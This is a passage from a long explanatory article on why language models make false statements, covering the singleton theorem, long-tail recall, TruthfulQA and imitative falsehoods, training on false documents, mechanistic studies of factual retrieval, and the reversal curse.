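The items $y$ are pieces of information, not tokens, because a text can express one fact in many ways. This makes the measure almost impossible to compute for a commercial model. A trigram model is well calibrated for single tokens but mostly writes gibberish.

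The theorem also requires facts that follow no pattern, and few facts are as random as birthdays. Most of the invented botanist's possible birthplaces were Swedish towns, some much more likely than others, so a guess would sometimes be right. The guarantee also weakens when a question has few possible answers. With only ten possible answers, nine of them wrong, the second term in the singleton formula is 2/9, or 22%, so a singleton rate of 20% no longer guarantees any errors.

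Finally, the argument assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the proportions differ. That seems right for people who ask about obscure subjects, but people who ask only about celebrities should see fewer errors.

### Why a model that can decline escapes

Kalai and Vempala say in their introduction that false statements are avoidable, despite their paper's title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. In the preprint of the later paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never makes a false statement. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it answers everything else with "I don't know".

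The formula accommodates this system through $\delta$. Suppose that 20% of questions about birthdays concern people missing from the training text, and that a model answers all of these with "I don't know". The model declines far more often than the text does, because the people who wrote the text would have known the dates and given them. As a result, $\delta$ rises to about 20% and the minimum error rate falls to zero. A model that declines when it lacks the answer is therefore miscalibrated in this technical sense. Pretraining discourages such miscalibration, but post-training can optimize for other goals, so the theorem applies only to base models.

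Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The *Nature* version of the theorem allows for any number of such answers, and a calibrated model learns to give them about as often as they appear in the text. It would need to decline the specific questions whose answers it doesn't know, but next-token prediction on other people's admissions of ignorance doesn't teach it which questions those are. Post-training often fails to teach this too, and much of the reason is how developers score models, which a later section covers.

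Kalai and colleagues briefly review other kinds of impossibility results. They list Xu and colleagues (2024) among those who consider hallucination inevitable, and cite the same work for errors on problems that are too hard to compute, such as decoding an encrypted message without the key. Giving someone's birthday requires no such computation. A model can validly answer "I don't know" to either kind of question, so hardness alone doesn't force it to say anything false.

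Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) study a trade-off between validity and breadth. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The database with a calculator lacks breadth, since it produces no false statements but few statements of any kind. These results are compatible with the singleton theorem. A system can avoid false statements if it gives up breadth or calibration, and giving up some of either may be worthwhile for a product that answers questions.

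### Accuracy and the number of training documents

This mathematics does not show how well real models learn facts they have seen. In the classic study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to individual trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

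The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, so the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web text, then trained another without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed, but hardly changed on questions with few relevant documents, because the first model had done badly on those too. The drop is good evidence that accuracy depends on the documents themselves.

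BLOOM made far more errors than the singleton theorem requires. If a third of the ten documents relevant to a question contain the answer, that answer appeared about three times in the training data. The theorem gives no reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly, yet BLOOM got three-quarters of these questions wrong. Most of its errors on rare facts must therefore have come from failing to learn or recall facts that were in its training data.

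Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to do well on questions about the rarest facts. They extrapolated from a single family of models, and their estimate was probably too high. Claude Fable 5.2 now correctly answers most of the deliberately hard questions in AA-Omniscience, although the two tests' questions are too different for a direct comparison.

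Frequency and size still affect recall in newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Across 16 of these models, from four families, the number of weights and the amount of training text on a reference's topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall. Within single families, they explained 74% to 94%. The effect of size supports the suggestion that models invent references when they have too little room to store titles reliably. Missing facts alone explain this effect less well.

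A model that fails to recall a rare fact may still have stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Models had stored facts from both groups at nearly the same rate, but had more trouble recalling the rare ones. Page views are only a proxy for how often a fact appears in the training data, since a fact on a little-read page may also appear on several other websites.

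Open training data now allows more exact counts. *LUMOS* (2026) searches the entire pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model, and selects people and things whose names occur in it exactly once. Counts like these could help test the singleton theorem on a real pretrained model, but a name that occurs once can come with several facts, and a search for exact strings misses other spellings.

### Experiments that change the share of singletons

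A more direct test is to control how often each fact appears in the training data and measure how many false statements the model produces. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) began with *bigram* models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and the year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some statements more than others. As the singleton rate rose, the share of false statements rose almost linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

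The slope is half what it would be if the rate of false statements equalled the singleton rate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns used the inequality only to choose what to vary and did not test it. Bigram models can also combine details from different films. If a director made two films, the model can start with the cast of one and finish with the year of the other. In a sample of fixed size, more singletons mean more different films and so more opportunities to mix them up, which probably accounts for part of the increase in false statements.

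Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, training sets with fewer singletons led to fewer false statements. The researchers also deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each in the last stage of training. With a singleton rate of about 28%, the smaller T5 model's rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%, and its accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same. Presumably the model wrote more often about the people in the repeated biographies.

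In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, the same treatment increased false statements, but repeating biographies at the start of training reduced them by 8% to 10%. Adding miscalibration can therefore reduce false statements, as the theorem allows, but not reliably. The study appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. Its two named reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, are evidently Kalai and Vempala, who were well qualified to check it but had an interest in the result.

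*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science, some unseen statements are much more plausible than others, and a correct guess about one is a discovery. The researchers fine-tuned two larger open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given elements and properties. A singleton here was a combination of elements that appeared once in the training set. The researchers raised the share of singletons from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while keeping the training set the same size.

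Both models then found more of the materials that entered a public database after the training examples were collected. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also looked at unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training set. In that test, a higher share of singletons led to more correct new formulas and more false ones. The gain in discoveries persisted when every training set contained the same number of different element combinations, so the variety of combinations alone doesn't explain it. The gain disappeared when gpt-oss-20b trained on the same examples three or five times, which also made its calibration worse at high singleton rates.

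These results come from fine-tuning, and a combination of elements is a looser unit than a fact. The scoring also accepts only formulas that match the database exactly, so it may reject a proposal that would work. Even so, the experiment shows why it would be costly to stop a model from ever going beyond what it has read. If the plausible unseen statements that a model makes are true with an average probability of $\gamma$, then

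$$\frac{\text{new true statements}}{\text{new false statements}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$ the model makes one false statement for every discovery, and at $\gamma = 0.1$ it makes nine.

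## What false statements in the training data contribute

The singleton theorem assumes that every statement in the training text is true. Real training text also contains myths, advertising slogans, conspiracy theories and outdated facts, and a model learns these the same way it learns everything else. When asked which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get, models often answer "Gillette". *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering models' output, suggests that this answer comes from advertising slogans in the training data.

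A language model can repeat falsehoods from its training data as well as invent them. In the earlier example, no page gives Uppsala as Elsa Norrby's birthplace, so a model that names Uppsala has invented it. But suppose that 100 pages discuss what happens to people who crack their knuckles, and 70 of them state that it causes arthritis. The training loss is lowest if the model gives that false answer a probability of 70%. A model that learns its training text better should invent less, but it may repeat more of the text's mistakes.

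### TruthfulQA and popular myths

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test this prediction. They call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is a likely continuation in the kind of text the model trained on. When GPT-3 was asked for 1,241 × 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. That error isn't an imitative falsehood, because the model made it by not having learned to multiply well enough.

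The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong and dropped the ones that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful.

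The best result, from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was 58%. A person with internet access scored 94%. With the standard prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful:

| Weights in GPT-3 | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

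When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model explained that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The finding is less dramatic when informativeness is also counted. The largest model gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative (last column), and much of the smallest model's lead in truthfulness came from answers that were true but useless. Still, the share of false answers rose from 63% for the smallest model to about 80% for the largest.

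Lin and colleagues had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so the cause could have been something other than imitation, such as odd wording. But GPT-Neo/J, a family of models they hadn't used to select questions, showed the same trend, and paraphrasing the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Imitation is the most likely explanation, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, also classifies the result as "unwanted imitation". However, Lin and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of answers and did not look for the myths in GPT-3's training text.

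### What newer models changed

The trend soon reversed. In *WebGPT* (2021), which gave GPT-3 a web browser and trained it on human feedback, larger models gave more answers that were both truthful and informative. Lin and colleagues later added results for other models, including InstructGPT, and its largest models also improved with size. They improved so slowly that a simple extrapolation gave an InstructGPT with 10<sup>20</sup> weights a score of only 48% on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark.

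Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often score highest on the benchmark, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Even base models now seem to improve with size, though they still score well below assistants of similar general ability. This gap suggests that post-training can stop a model from repeating myths it learned in pretraining.

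Post-training doesn't always have this effect. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after instruction tuning and preference alignment. However, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on that version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. Models ranked much the same on both versions, so they probably hadn't exploited the flaw much.

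The new version has a similar problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) picked the correct answer 68.9% of the time using six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. The number of negations helped most, presumably because the correct answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped repeating myths.

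Avoiding myths is also a different skill from recalling facts. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), where models wrote their own answers, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered 70% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully but only 4% of SimpleQA questions correctly. These scores somewhat exaggerate the gap, because only TruthfulQA gives credit for evasive answers.

### Facts that were true when written

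A 2015 web page that names Barack Obama as the US president was correct at the time. The training loss has no term for the date, so a model that predicts the page well learns a statement that is now false. If a town elected a new mayor shortly before a developer collected the training text, 900 pages might name the old mayor and 100 the new one. The prediction with the lowest loss would then give the old mayor a 90% probability, unless the context indicates the date. If the election came after the developer collected the text, no page would name the new mayor.

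Reviews, including *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), often list outdated text as a possible cause of false statements, but there is less evidence on how much it matters. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extended TruthfulQA to other languages, found that models handled universal knowledge better than questions that depend on time or context. Some of the non-existent software packages that models import are ones that programmers have abandoned. None of these studies measures what share of false statements were once true. Answer keys also go out of date, so a correct answer can be marked wrong. The revised TruthfulQA drops some questions for this reason.

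### Whether the errors agree with one another

Training text often contains both true and false statements about the same thing. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what a model learns from such text by training small transformers from scratch on math problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one set of training data and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

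Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the model gives the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one, as earlier studies did, can be misleading. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong ones 5%, the correct solution is ten times as likely as any wrong one, but the wrong ones together are just as likely as the correct one.

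With random errors in the training data, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a 59.0% share of the probability. With the consistent false rules, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the two solutions were equally long, so the model had essentially no preference for the truth. Models with 3.5 to 26 million weights showed no preference even with random errors, though they also put a lot of probability on solutions they had never seen, which lowers the measure.

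Larger models gave similar results on new problems. In a third set of training data, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which error appeared, so a model could learn to predict the error.

| Errors in the training data | 474 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Predictable from one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
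| None | 97.2% | 99.0% |

A share of 43% doesn't mean that the models favoured the false solution. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the wrong one that the digit pointed to, the correct one had a share of 65% in the 474-million-weight model. The models may just have been worse at the arithmetic.

The frequency of a consistent error strongly affected whether models preferred it. Models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs when the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it produced 80%. Models also failed to favor the truth over consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", and trained models on a mix of the altered and original paragraphs. The models gave the original paragraph the higher probability slightly less than half the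 time.

The title refers to the idea that a model can store a consistent set of falsehoods as compactly as the truth, but has to memorise random errors one by one. Two experiments designed to confirm this did not, and Krestnikov now treats compression only as an interpretation. In an exception to the main result, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time when a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem.

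These models are tiny, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. If the result carries over, it would help explain why myths are so persistent. People who mistype a date produce many different wrong dates, but people who believe that breaking a mirror brings bad luck all say it lasts seven years.

### From false documents to answers and decisions

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each false fact appeared 1,000 times. Control models received the same training with the true capitals. The researchers then compared the true and false capitals as endings for five kinds of sentence. The models trained on false statements gave the false capital the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

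The researchers also tested whether the false facts affected the model's decisions. In a game with eight city cards, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed program then chose the card that best fitted the answers. It chose the false capital in 2.7% to 21.3% of games, only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than with the control models.

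The program can correct any single wrong answer, which hides some of the effect, but the gap existed before the program chose a card. The smallest model always favoured the false capital in the direct test. On a single question that distinguished the two capitals, however, it favoured the answer matching the false one only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls. The model had learned to complete a sentence with the false capital, and this carried over only partly to a differently worded question.

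Training on false statements also caused mistakes other than choosing the false capital. With Gemma-2-9B, the program chose the right card in 61.7% of games, down from 88.1% with the control, and the false capital accounted for less than half of the drop. Retraining on the truth didn't always restore accuracy. In an experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, corrected models favoured the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program still chose it in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. It rarely chose the false capital in these games, so the models seem to have lost the ability to answer the questions rather than retained the false answer. In another experiment, where the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

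Tian and Rizoiu's other case was a false claim that had circulated on Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, of whom 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. After training on text that included 100 passages from such posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires. Models trained on corrected posts did so in 3 of 36, and models trained on unrelated text in 1 of 36. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson.

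Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a model can repeat a learned falsehood and add an invented number in the same sentence. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When the training passages gave the correct number, 24, but described the charges as "arrests for arson", 58% of answers mentioned such arrests. No answers mentioned them when the passages gave 183 but described the charges correctly.

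The experiments show that false documents can cause false answers, but they used much higher concentrations of these documents than most falsehoods reach in pretraining. The bushfire results also come from one story and three training runs per condition.

### Tracing errors to their sources

If a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for the source of a false statement. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train one of the OLMo models. Its index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase quickly, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest passages in a model's response that occur word for word in the training text, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each, all in about 4.5 seconds.

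Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's output and a training document does not show that the document caused the output. The document may quote the claim to refute it, or the model may have learned the claim from a page with different wording.

Estimates of how many errors come from false sources depend heavily on the kind of error. Ravichander and colleagues found many of the invented package names in pretraining text, along with 65% of the 49 false terms they could check from models' simplified versions of texts. They also looked for the false details that OLMo had added to news summaries. They read ten relevant documents for each detail and found no support for any of the details. These results don't give a general estimate of how many errors come from false sources, because names and terms can also occur in a document that contains nothing false.

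Removing every falsehood from the training text wouldn't eliminate errors, since Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model can make them even when trained only on true statements. False sources best explain mistakes that many people also make and that a model repeats however the question is worded. They don't explain well why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, because a page with a wrong date would tend to produce the same wrong date each time. Models make many of their errors on obscure birthdays, dissertations and botanists, but few people have written anything false about these subjects, so false training data probably accounts for only a small share of those errors.

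## How stored facts are retrieved and how retrieval fails

A language model can have a fact stored in its weights and still give a wrong answer because it fails to retrieve the fact. Zhang and colleagues' method CoDA, for example, got models to give rarer answers that they had stored but did not otherwise give. Researchers study retrieval by blocking or replacing parts of a model's internal activity and checking whether the answer changes.

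### The path of one fact through the layers

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied two early open models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Each prompt contains a *subject* (Beats Music) and a *relation* (who owns it), and the model has to supply the *attribute* (Apple).

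Retrieval begins at the last token of the subject's name, the first position where the model can process the whole name. The early layers add information about the subject there. Geva and colleagues read this information by calculating which tokens would score highest if the model stopped at a given layer, a technique called the *logit lens*. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens at layer 22 included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive feedforward layers early in GPT-2, that share fell by about 88%. Switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%, so most of the information must come from the feedforward layers.

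At the last position in the prompt, the model then has to identify which attribute is requested and retrieve it. The researchers tested this by blocking attention from the last position to particular words, across several neighbouring layers at a time. Attention weights come from a softmax over scores, so setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight $e^{-\infty} = 0$. Blocking the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the information about the subject does.

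Attention layers usually extract the attribute. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's update to the last position, compared with 31.3% for feedforward layers. Before extraction, the attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so attention does more than copy the top-ranked token. In 30% of GPT-2's extractions, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject's name to the attribute, so attention layers seem to store some facts too.

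The logit lens only approximates what a list of numbers represents, especially in early layers, and blocking attention in some layers can't remove information that already moved in earlier ones. But the blocking experiments are interventions, so they are good evidence that these models depended on this route for questions they answered correctly.

In the invented example of Elsa Norrby, the early layers would have to add "Växjö" to the model's representation of the last token of her name, and attention would have to select it after "was born in". If the early layers add only that she was a Swedish botanist, attention has no birthplace to select. If they add both Växjö and the town where she worked, attention may select the wrong one.

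### Several routes to the same fact

Later work broadly confirms this account but complicates it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the layers that must process a name before a model can answer. They tested newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

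The researchers first found the layer after which Merkel's name needed no more processing. They then skipped as many of the earlier layers as possible, substituting activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer changed from "German" to "English", at least one of the skipped layers was necessary. In the paper's illustration, the embedding of Merkel's name can go straight to layer 4 without changing the answer, but not to layer 5.

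For most facts, the necessary processing ended in the early to middle layers, as in the older models. But it took more than one layer, and these layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, longer and deeper than the first, that produced the same answer. The researchers found these alternatives by intervening in prompts that the models already answered correctly, so the finding doesn't mean that an alternative set produces the correct answer whenever recall fails.

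The roles of attention and feedforward layers also vary between model designs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feedforward layers matter most in GPT-type models but finds that attention layers hold more of the factual associations in Qwen models.

Some questions also have different correct answers at different times, such as who was president of the United States in a given year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identifies two parallel routes for answering such questions in four open models. In one, the year changes the information at the subject's name before attention reads it. In the other, the last position attends directly to the year, and feedforward layers there favour the answer that fits it. The models use both routes for most questions, and the effects add up. Because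 recall here means choosing among several stored facts, a model can retrieve a real fact from the wrong year.

### Where recall breaks down

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined the same pathway when models gave wrong answers. They tested three open models with 6 to 7 billion weights on fill-in-the-blank questions and applied the logit lens to the output of every feedforward layer at the end of the subject's name.

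If the true answer did not rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any of these outputs, they called the mistake an *enrichment* error, meaning the early layers had supplied too little information. If the answer ranked that high in at least one, they called the mistake an *extraction* error, meaning the information was available but attention failed to select it.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Enrichment errors, of all errors | Extraction errors, of all errors |
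|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment errors because it lacks general knowledge. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that GPT-J is slightly more accurate than Pythia.

The top 1% is also a generous limit, because the answer has to rank among the top 320 tokens in only one of Llama-2's 32 layers. "Växjö" might rank that high just because Norrby was Swedish, even if the model never stored her birthplace. Some of the errors counted as extraction errors may therefore come from missing facts.

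An intervention experiment also supports the distinction. The researchers added random noise to the subject's embeddings and kept the noise that moved the model towards the true answer. They then swapped the outputs of single layers between the noisy and ordinary runs to see which layers affected the answer. The lower feedforward layers at the subject mattered most for enrichment errors, and the upper attention layers at the last position mattered most for extraction errors.

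The two kinds of error also differed on measures that didn't use the logit lens. In extraction errors, the subject's embedding had a strong association with the true answer (1.17 on average) but a stronger one with the false answer (1.69). This looks like the competition between associations described earlier. In enrichment errors, both associations were weaker, at 0.47 for the true answer and 0.81 for the false one. Enrichment errors also persisted through 86% of the random disturbances, compared with 45% for extraction errors, presumably because the model had no correct answer readily available.

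Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but in their table those errors have the lower entropy (4.54 against 4.76), which means the models were slightly more certain.

### Wrong answers about known facts

A more direct way to show that a model has stored a fact is to get the model to state it. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat about the same facts in several wordings and studied the facts it got right with one wording and wrong with another. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but it completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

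The researchers counted that answer as an error, though it isn't a false statement about Barrow. They sorted about 200 errors by hand, and just over half named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were uncertain or irrelevant answers.

The subject's popularity did not significantly predict which type of error the model made. Jiang and colleagues measured popularity by a year's views of the relevant Wikipedia pages. The sample contained 28 wrong names, 12 uncertain answers and 11 irrelevant answers for the least popular subjects, and 28 wrong names, 9 uncertain answers and 14 irrelevant answers for the most popular.

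Popularity may still affect recall. Each of the four popularity groups in the table contains about 50 errors, so the table can't show how error rates differ between groups. The study also left out facts that the model never got right, which probably removed many obscure ones. Its main text reports a weak link between low popularity and the rate of recall failure, while its appendix reports no significant relation.

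When the model answered wrongly, the correct answer usually failed to emerge at the last position. At the layer where it did best, the correct answer ranked first for only 31% of these prompts, compared with 78% of the prompts the model answered correctly. In successful recall, the answer's probability rose sharply around layer 20 of 32. Wrong answers showed no such jump and were often detectable from the earliest layers, before the model had finished processing the question. In some cases, the correct answer appeared in the middle layers, but later layers suppressed it.

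Jiang and colleagues found that feedforward layers near the end of the network contributed more to wrong answers than attention did, while Yu and colleagues attributed most of Llama-2's errors to attention. Both could be right if attention fails to bring the correct attribute to the last position and the feedforward layers there then strengthen whatever guess is already present. Neither group tested this sequence directly.

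### Facts that work in one direction

Models have more trouble retrieving a fact when a change of wording reverses its order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" did not learn "B is A". A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be able to say who Tereshkova was but not who the first woman in space was.

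The researchers invented celebrities so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. Some descriptions came after the name, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others came before it. Each of the 30 facts in a group appeared in 30 different wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and tested it with new questions.

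| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% accuracy is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders didn't help. But the models could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so they had no general difficulty with the logic.

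Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they asked about the same pairs in reverse, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" (Tom Cruise), it was right only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly in all of these pairs, so its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 33%. Some of the drop could come from training that discourages models from revealing information about individuals, but base models without that training had the same difficulty.

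The recall pathway offers a likely explanation. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" teaches the model to add her name to the information at "Cruise". A question that mentions only Pfeiffer never activates that information. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model whose associations sit in one matrix, with separate blocks for the two directions. Training on the forward direction alone leaves the reverse block at zero. For every wrong name, the difference in scores is then

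$$z_{\text{correct name}} - z_{\text{wrong name}} = 0$$

so the model has no reason to prefer the right name, which matches the result for the invented celebrities.

Changing the training largely removes the problem. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% of reversed questions right on a task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on both ordinary text and reversed text in which names stayed intact, which also helped. They argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because many facts are rare and may never appear in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, found nearly equal accuracy in both directions when the training data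 contained both orders.

Even a model that can recall a fact in both directions may just store it twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), models trained to fill in hidden parts of sentences could answer reversed questions. But their internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and accuracy fell to 0% if training never hid the part that came first, because the models needed practice in predicting that part from the rest.

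Not every sentence should work in reverse, since "Oslo is a city" doesn't make Oslo the right answer to a request for a city's name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a proper reversal test as one that swaps the two names and inverts the relation, so that "is the mother of" becomes "is the child of".

Recent models still have this difficulty. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had more trouble with reversed questions than with direct ones when tested on facts from Wikipedia. When the questions were multiple-choice, the models did no worse on the reversed versions. The paper takes this as evidence that models have the reversed facts but can't recall them. Another possible explanation is that a multiple-choice question includes the missing name, so the model can start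 from each name and check it in the direction it learned.

### How recall develops during training

The early layers can't build up information about a person until training has stored it there. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, described earlier, the model learned who was born where only after a long plateau, and at that point it also began to make confident false statements about people outside the training data.

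During this plateau, the model was developing the attention that recall depends on. Zucchet and colleagues explain the delay by how training distributes corrections. Suppose the model predicts the wrong birthplace. If the last position draws heavily on the person's name, the correction goes mainly to the activity at the name, where feedforward layers can store the fact. If it draws on all the surrounding words, the correction is spread across words unrelated to the person. Very early in training, the model's attention was even less useful for learning these facts than random attention, because it concentrated on words like "born" that predict only the kind of answer.

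The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model could develop its attention on the frequent names and then use it for the rest. But the rare people took longer to learn. Training first on a smaller group and then on everyone combined the advantages of uneven and even mixtures. With 128,000 people, this method reached 94.9% accuracy. A model that learned 83,000 people almost perfectly and made no guesses about the others would have scored about 63%.

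Further training can damage what the model has stored. When Zucchet and colleagues trained the finished model on new people, its accuracy on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network without attention showed the same forgetting, so the damage was probably to the associations in the feedforward layers. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final loss of accuracy but did not prevent the initial drop.

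### Missing facts and facts out of reach

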